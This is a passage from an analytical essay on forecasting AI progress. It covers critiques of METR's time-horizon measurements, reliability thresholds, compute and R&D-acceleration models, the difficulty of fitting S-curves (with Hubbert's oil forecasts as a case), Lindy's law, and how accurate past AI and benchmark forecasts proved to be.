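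### Are the tasks and timings good enough?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer scores them all, few penalize a single mistake, and none involve working with anyone else. Kwa and colleagues had pointed this out themselves. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works, and no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half.

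METR replies that AI systems did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. If so, messiness delays a milestone without preventing it. But the tasks in METR's own collection were only mildly messy, and the tests of judgement in November 2026 suggest that some work is much messier.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, often with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends across domains, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten, so the software trend alone is not enough to predict when "human-level AI" will arrive.

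Witkin considers the human timings an even bigger problem. METR had about three successful attempts per task, and it recruited the testers mostly through its employees' professional contacts. It also paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly, although it offered bonuses for speed. On a task that took four hours on average, a tester paid $80 an hour would earn another $80 by taking an extra hour, but would get a $320 bonus for being the fastest to succeed. Testers with no chance of being fastest had less reason to hurry.

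There is direct evidence that the timings are long by the standards of people who know the code. When METR took problems from its own software, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained it. The AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would suggest, and worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

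This kind of error shifts the whole line without changing its slope, as long as it is about the same for short and long tasks. Witkin's point about leaked answers is harder to dismiss this way. About a third of the tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions, and newer models may have memorised more of them than older models did, which would exaggerate the growth in capability as well as its level.

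### The 50 percent bar

Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus object that a success rate of 50 percent is far too low for most jobs. METR answers that the 80 percent horizon grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days. The 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, or 2.3 doublings behind, so requiring the higher success rate delays a milestone by about 16 months on the original trend. Requiring 99 percent would delay it by several years, if the fitted curve can be trusted that far.

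At a model's 50 percent horizon, the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's measured horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who learned which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for those.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple explanation for why longer tasks are harder. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. Its success rate then halves with every additional h of task length, as a radioactive substance halves with every half-life:

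p = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for p = 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of 0.32h, about a third of the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizons in METR's 2026 figures are shorter, between a tenth and a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. This may be partly because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so models fail some short ones for reasons unrelated to length.

### Benchmarks and real research

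In November 2026 Naam compared METR's trend with figures AI companies published about their own work. He calculated that agents succeeded 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from the Epoch index and METR's horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. He concluded that charts of such trends are badly misleading about both present ability and future growth.

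OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents did on their own, in two ranges of length. Treating the tasks in each range as having its middle length on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula turns these rates into time horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
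| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon is very short and grew by only about 30 percent in seven months, which agrees with Naam. At 50 percent, it grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is faster than METR's original trend and somewhat slower than its latest one. Agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

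The 80 percent figures are the less certain of the two, because they extend a curve fitted to tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. Two points are too few to test how well the curve fits. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

The gap in level may come partly from differences in how familiar people were with the code. A working week is about 18 times the implied 2.2 hours at OpenAI, and METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, that difference could account for most of the gap at 50 percent, but it is too small to account for Naam's 33-fold gap at 80 percent.

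The effect of this gap on a forecast depends on how fast the horizon for real work grows. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take about two years at the five-month pace but almost eight years at the pace implied by OpenAI's 80 percent horizon. Someone who needs dependable AI therefore has good reason to expect it much later than METR's main chart suggests. The 50 percent figure is more relevant to someone who can check the results and discard failures.

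Success rates also vary widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69 percent for communication and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The agents' work often looked finished but contained mistakes that people had to correct.

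### If compute growth slows

All these trends come from years in which training compute grew very quickly. Whitfill and colleagues, whose forecast of a seven-year delay came up earlier, built their model from two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon depends on effective compute. The second is that the gain from algorithmic progress, A, grows according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · E^a

where E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and a and b are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^a / A^b. That rate can stay constant only if E^a and A^b grow equally fast, so

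growth rate of A = (a/b) × growth rate of E

If training and experimental compute grow together, and the time horizon is a power of effective compute, then halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which lengthens a doubling time of seven months to fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and horizon in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share algorithms. The horizon rose roughly as a power of compute, though it levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute. They then used OpenAI's projection that compute will grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that projection, a one-month horizon at 50 percent success is delayed from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent success the delay is seven years rather than four, because that milestone comes later and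 more of the progress toward it falls in the years of slower compute growth.

The horizon has already grown faster than the model predicts. In OpenAI's projection, compute grows at about the old rate through 2026, so the horizon should have kept doubling every seven months, but it doubled in about four. One likely cause is that reasoning models and reinforcement learning gave developers a new way to turn compute into ability, which the old relation between the two could not have captured.

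The model also assumes that only experiments limit how fast algorithms improve, leaving out the people or AI systems needed to plan and run them. This assumption rules out AI speeding up its own development through better software alone. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour as a second input. Progress then slows in line with compute only if growth in labour also slows, and AI that does research would speed up that growth.

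### If AI speeds up AI research

METR investigated this possibility at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and limited the claim to well-specified tasks.

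The main evidence that progress has sped up is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

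METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but stressed that this number is very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and everything else added 0.2. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant and had not handed it whole projects. In informal polls, employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

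Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (KSL).

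METR also acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but in the compute-slowdown model, algorithms improve through compute for experiments. The model could therefore account for some of the acceleration without any contribution from AI if Anthropic greatly increased its experiments. But if METR is right about the 80 percent, the model leaves out what had become the main source of extra speed at one leading company.

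The two effects could also offset each other. If AI keeps research at twice its old pace while the growth of compute halves, and the effects simply multiply, the time horizon goes back to doubling about every seven months. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress in the next 12 months. However, it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

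## Can past data show when growth will slow?

Nothing physical can keep doubling forever, so growth must slow at some point. People often make this point in reply to AI forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, though growth may not trace a neat S as it slows. A forecaster also needs to know when growth will slow or at what level, and past data alone rarely contain that information.

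### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Take four hypothetical quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every year. One grows exponentially forever. The others follow logistic curves with different ceilings L:

x(t) = L · 2^t / (L − 1 + 2^t)

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 7.99 | 7.94 |
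| 5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years, growth curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 differ by only 3 percent. By year 10, the curve with the lowest ceiling is easy to tell from the others, but it is already halfway to that ceiling.

AI measurements are much less precise than 3 percent. METR (2026) wrote in March that its choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every 131 days but is following a logistic curve. It would take about 14 months to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half, growing fivefold, while exponential growth would have made it nine times as long. That difference, a factor of 1.8, is within METR's margin of error, even though the horizon would have only one doubling left.

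Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why better measurements would not fully solve the problem. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three perfect measurements would be enough to determine it. But that works only if the real process is exactly logistic. Suppose instead that growth continues at its full rate until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and only then starts to slow:

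growth rate = k · min(1, 2 − 2x/L)

Below the halfway point this curve is exactly exponential, whatever L is, so the ceiling can't be estimated there even from an infinite number of perfect measurements. Early sales of a new product can be similarly uninformative, because the first buyers are enthusiasts and their behaviour may be a poor guide to how many other people will want one. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics that followed the same curve for 18 days and then diverged sharply, because most of the population had a different level of immunity in each.

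Biologists have the same difficulty with growing cells and populations. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes that early data determine the growth rate but not the maximum size. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows that early data combined with data from the middle of the curve still leave an extremely wide range of possible maximum sizes.

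According to Sandberg and colleagues, forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway usually make the mistake of placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. When the researchers refitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as it spread, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real inflection point arrived. A paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021, the number of cases was at least ten times as high.

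### A logistic curve for METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had said that such a curve would put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

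The two results differ largely because the researchers measured error differently. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 10 percent error is 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 but 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and after squaring, the second counts about 27 million times as much. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. That is reasonable if errors in hours are what matter, but most of the evidence for or against exponential growth comes from the older models.

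A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so doubling the horizon on the inflection date gives the ceiling. METR had measured a horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating between them gives 103 minutes on the inflection date, 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

A logistic curve with this ceiling and inflection date, drawn through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes, also fits other 2025 models well. It gives 134 minutes for GPT-5, which METR measured at 138, and 55 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR measured at 56. But it gives about 4 seconds for GPT-4, which METR measured at more than 5 minutes. A fit that minimizes squared error in minutes gives this miss little weight because it is only about 5 minutes.

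Models were passing the ceiling by the time the paper came out. In December 2025, METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but Ge and colleagues did not include it. That estimate alone could not rule out their curve, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at 12 hours.

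This comparison is somewhat unfair because METR had enlarged its set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 5.3 hours. In its March analysis, METR also found that the 12-hour figure falls by up to 35 percent with other reasonable curves for success against task length, and to 7 hours 11 minutes when tasks with public solutions are left out. Both results are still above 5.3 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, even the bottom of the interval was 8.5 hours.

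The curve failed as a forecast, but Ge and colleagues had written that they did not mean it as a rigorous one. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and said that nobody could rule out either possibility from data alone. Their curve is good evidence for that. It typically missed the 15 models by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, yet the exponential came much closer to later results. But their conclusion went beyond the data by describing growth as "plateauing or possibly linear".

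### Several S-curves in a row

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the contribution of training it to reason, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves, with estimated inflection points in November 2024 for b and June 2026 for r. The combined forecast stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. It stayed accurate longer than the single-curve forecast but was also too low, since by autumn the measured horizon had risen well above even METR's original trend.

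The idea behind the model is more useful than the forecast. Ge and colleagues prove a result about the product of several logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Suppose there are five curves, each representing one technology and initially growing at rate 1. The product initially grows at rate 5. As each technology passes its inflection point, it stops contributing, and the product's growth rate falls to 4, then 3, and so on until the last one levels off. On a logarithmic chart the product bends only gently, and a few years of noisy data could easily look like a straight line.

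In that result all five technologies exist from the start, so growth has to slow, but it need not slow if new ones keep arriving. Suppose each new method raises the time horizon tenfold over two years and then produces no further gains. If each method arrives just as the previous one levels off, the horizon grows a thousandfold in six years, and the trend is roughly exponential even though every method behind it has levelled off. If the fourth method is two years late, the horizon stays flat for two years, and no one could have foreseen this from the first six years of data.

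AI progress has partly followed this pattern. Developers got most of their gains from larger training runs until reasoning models gave them another source. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus suspects that much of the improvement in early 2026 came from a third source, tools around the model such as code interpreters and programs that check its work. He objects that METR's chart does not show how the improvements were made, and that nobody knows whether the curve will continue. If he is right about the tools, developers found a new source of progress soon after the last one, which is mildly encouraging for the trend but does not guarantee that they will find the next one in time to sustain it.

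Growth also doesn't have to slow gradually from one method to the next. In the five-technology example the growth rate only falls, but METR's measured doubling time got shorter after 2023. A new method can speed up the trend when an older one is reaching its limits, which makes a slowdown even harder to predict.

### Hubbert's oil curve

Forecasting when growth will slow is much easier if the forecaster knows the ceiling from a source other than the growth data. The best-known attempt to forecast this way is *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), by the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert. American oil production had grown by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and more slowly since. To forecast when this growth would end, Hubbert started from the amount of oil in the ground instead of extending the production data.

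Production of a finite resource begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a chart of yearly production, the area under the whole curve is the total amount anyone will ever extract. Hubbert used geologists' surveys to estimate that total at 150 billion barrels of oil for the United States, of which companies had already produced about 52.5 billion. Production was still rising, and old fields decline slowly, so he had to reserve some of the remaining oil for a long decline. Few curve shapes met these constraints, and he concluded that production would peak around 1965.

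He then supposed that the estimate was 50 billion barrels too low, or eight times the oil in the giant East Texas field. Raising the estimate by a third delayed the predicted peak by only five years, to about 1970, because production was high enough to use up the extra oil quickly.

American production did peak in 1970 and then fell for most of the next four decades, as Hubbert had predicted. But his totals covered only oil that companies could extract with the techniques of the 1950s. He expected better techniques to slow the decline without moving the peak much. In the 2000s, companies learned to extract oil from shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing. This increased the amount of oil they could recover, and in 2018 production passed its 1970 record.

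His forecast for the world was less successful. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and expected a peak around 2000, but production was still rising well after that. He also thought the world production curve had passed its inflection point in 1951 or 1952, but output kept doubling about every ten years until the 1973 oil crisis. Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of later forecasts of an imminent world peak, nearly all of them wrong so far, even though oil is finite and data on it is plentiful.

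Hubbert's success in the United States therefore owed a lot to independent knowledge of the ceiling, and his error came from treating that ceiling as fixed. AI forecasters are in a weaker position because they have nothing comparable to a geological survey for estimating the highest possible time horizon.

### Continuation as a default

In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that forecasters who don't understand a trend should expect it to continue. He listed cases in which people announced a slowdown too early, putting the logistic curve for METR's data first. The list also included the solar forecasts and the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline levelling off from the year of the projection.

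A list of sceptics' mistakes cannot show that trends usually continue, since the energy forecasters of the early 1970s wrongly expected a trend to continue. But Alexander also gave a rule, known as Lindy's law, for estimating how long a trend will last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of it in 1993.

Suppose a trend has lasted T years and we are looking at it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend has more than t years left, that fraction is less than T/(T + t). The probability of this is

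P(at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

Alexander counts the current AI trend from 2019, which makes T equal to 7:

| Further years | Chance the trend lasts at least that long |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 14 | 33% |
| 63 | 10% |

The trend has a 22 percent chance of ending within two years. The median time it has left is seven years, though Alexander writes that it should continue that long "on average". The mean is infinite because the probability of survival falls so slowly that very long survivals dominate the average.

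The rule supports confident extrapolation less than it may seem to. It gives growth only a 41 percent chance of continuing unbroken for ten more years, and that figure doesn't account for the possibility that the trend measures the wrong thing. Alexander says that people who expect a slowdown should either explain their model of AI progress or accept the rule. People who expect the trend to last for decades should do the same.

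One objection is that the starting date is a choice:

| Trend counted from | T | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in the time horizon, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

In his own explanation, Alexander counts from the last time a trend changed shape. METR's data suggest that growth sped up around 2024, so by that standard the last row may be the right one. The rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will end because progress slows down or because it speeds up.

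The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People pay most attention to a trend when it is dramatic, which may be more likely at some stages than at others. Sandberg and colleagues add that the rule can apply to a trend's duration but not to its level. A logistic curve spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling, so we should not assume that a quantity following one is about halfway up.

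The most serious objection to the rule is that we know something about AI. Alexander agrees, and offers the rule only to people who distrust every causal model. But even they have better evidence than the rule. When Farmer and Lafond tested trend extrapolation on past technology costs, the forecasts did not significantly overestimate progress up to 11 years ahead. These actual outcomes support starting from the assumption that a trend will continue, although costs are easier to forecast than abilities.

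### What can locate a bend

The best way to predict a slowdown is to know what will cause it. In a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person at first infects R₀ others. New infections start to fall once the immune share of the population reaches

1 − 1/R₀

If R₀ is 3, this happens when two-thirds of the population are immune. An epidemiologist could calculate that when only 1 percent have caught the disease, long before a fitted curve would show any sign of it. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that estimates of R₀ for a new disease are very uncertain at first, and that people change their behaviour once they hear the forecast.

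Knowing the growth rate of a logistic curve helps only partly in estimating its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling from five noisy points in the early half of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they used the true rate. Knowing the rate removed most of the bias, but it also raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19, so a single estimate was no more dependable. They also assumed from the start that the ceiling was at most 2, and a forecaster of AI could not assume such a limit.

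Forecasters understand some causes of AI progress much better than others. For example, they can use the world's supply of chips to calculate roughly when the leading companies' compute must stop quadrupling every year. This argument is like the heat calculation that predicted the end of rising clock speeds, and it deserves more weight than any S-curve fitted to the time horizon.

But it gives a date for a slowdown in compute growth, and growth in ability could slow earlier or later, depending on how many new methods researchers find and how much AI helps them. Outsiders know little about either, and access to a company's records does not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic remained very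 uncertain about it.

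## Have forecasts of AI progress been too fast or too slow?

AI forecasts have erred in different directions at different times. The famous forecasts of human-level AI from the 1950s and 1960s were decades too early. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, although some company leaders overestimated how soon it would replace workers.

### The early forecasts

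Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this forecast to his 1965 book on automation, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Simon was less bold about jobs, where he expected people to keep an advantage in flexible manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. As a claim about technology, the forecast was wrong by decades. In 1957 he had also said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the champion.

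The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation.

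None of these forecasts extended a measured trend. Some early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and that psychologists would soon work out how the mind operates. The failure of these forecasts is evidence about the judgement of enthusiastic experts, but little evidence about trend extrapolation. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three dated forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three did extend a trend in computing power.

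Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate how common the early optimism was. Most early AI papers gave no dates. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but this much-repeated quote is probably unreliable, because Minsky denied saying it and the article is full of errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. Simon was therefore more optimistic than most of his colleagues, but well over half of those surveyed also wrongly expected human-level AI by 2022.

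Some sceptics had good reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1961 that recognising patterns and understanding language might need a quite different kind of computer, one in which no single component has an easily described function. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the time in a 1965 report that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Muehlhauser guesses that at the time he might have believed the optimists after 15 hours of reading and sided with Shannon after 40, but he admits that hindsight makes this impossible to know.

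### Is AI always twenty years away?

People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The data gave little support to another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

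Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as Kurzweil and Moravec appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions again. Among researchers working on general AI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on general AI clearly expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

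Grace's organisation also made its own version of the list, with 65 predictions after removing duplicates and doubtful entries. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, all six predictions made before 1980 had AI arriving in less than 30 years, and the median for the whole set was 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so about one time in 64. People who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. A list of famous predictions therefore makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

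One of the original findings still holds after the corrections. The predictions often differ by 50 years or more, so most of them must be badly wrong.

### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each of four benchmarks. Sixty to seventy people took part through the platform Hypermind. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and another was the exam test MMLU. The first forecasts were for 30 June 2022:

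| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH score came close to the 52 percent that forecasters expected for 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was surprisingly high. He also paid about $2,500 to a group of forecasters with a strong record to predict the 2026 score, and they gave it only about a one in four chance of exceeding 50 percent.

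The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended on one model, Google's Minerva, which came out the day the forecasts closed. Compared with the best score a day earlier, about 7 percent, the same forecast would have been somewhat too high.

Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Steinhardt slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where accuracy reached 69.6 percent, and underestimated progress on MMLU, but that both results were well within his range. The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5 percent in July 2022, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4 percent. Steinhardt had combined the overall trend with a list of likely improvements, such as larger models and better prompts, but he forgot that larger models usually also train on more data.

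The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting mostly political and economic events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part and that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups differed on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and that superforecasters underestimated the scores most.

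According to Steinhardt's review, superforecasters in the first round gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score on MATH in 2024 would be above 55 percent, and it passed that level a year early. The AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80 percent. Many of the superforecasters had not taken Minerva into account and raised their forecasts in the second round, so some of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing about Minerva sooner.

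Not every group was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025:

| | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; people score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
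| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-Bench and FrontierMath include those of OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024. Most of these forecasters followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this before 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later, so a good record of forecasting scores a year ahead is weak evidence that someone is right about human-level AI.

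### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the widest recent comparison and covers the 18 months to October 2026. Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

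| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
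| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that a recent month or quarter is multiplied up to a full year. Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's but still far too low. For his other three formal forecasts, the results were within his stated ranges or on course to be. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) similarly reports that by early March, a January forecast of the time horizon for the whole year already seemed too low.

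The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, because he expected a wide gap between hard exercises with known answers and new discoveries. Armstrong and Sotala had argued that people can forecast steady work fairly well but have no way to forecast an insight, such as the solution to an open problem in mathematics. The error of almost 30 years supports their argument, although the argument gave no reason to expect that the forecasts would be too slow rather than too fast.

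*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has come close to the actual pace of AI progress, though many people considered it extreme. It describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. The organisation that wrote it estimated that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, according to Todd. The scenario still underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

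### Would a plain extrapolation have done better?

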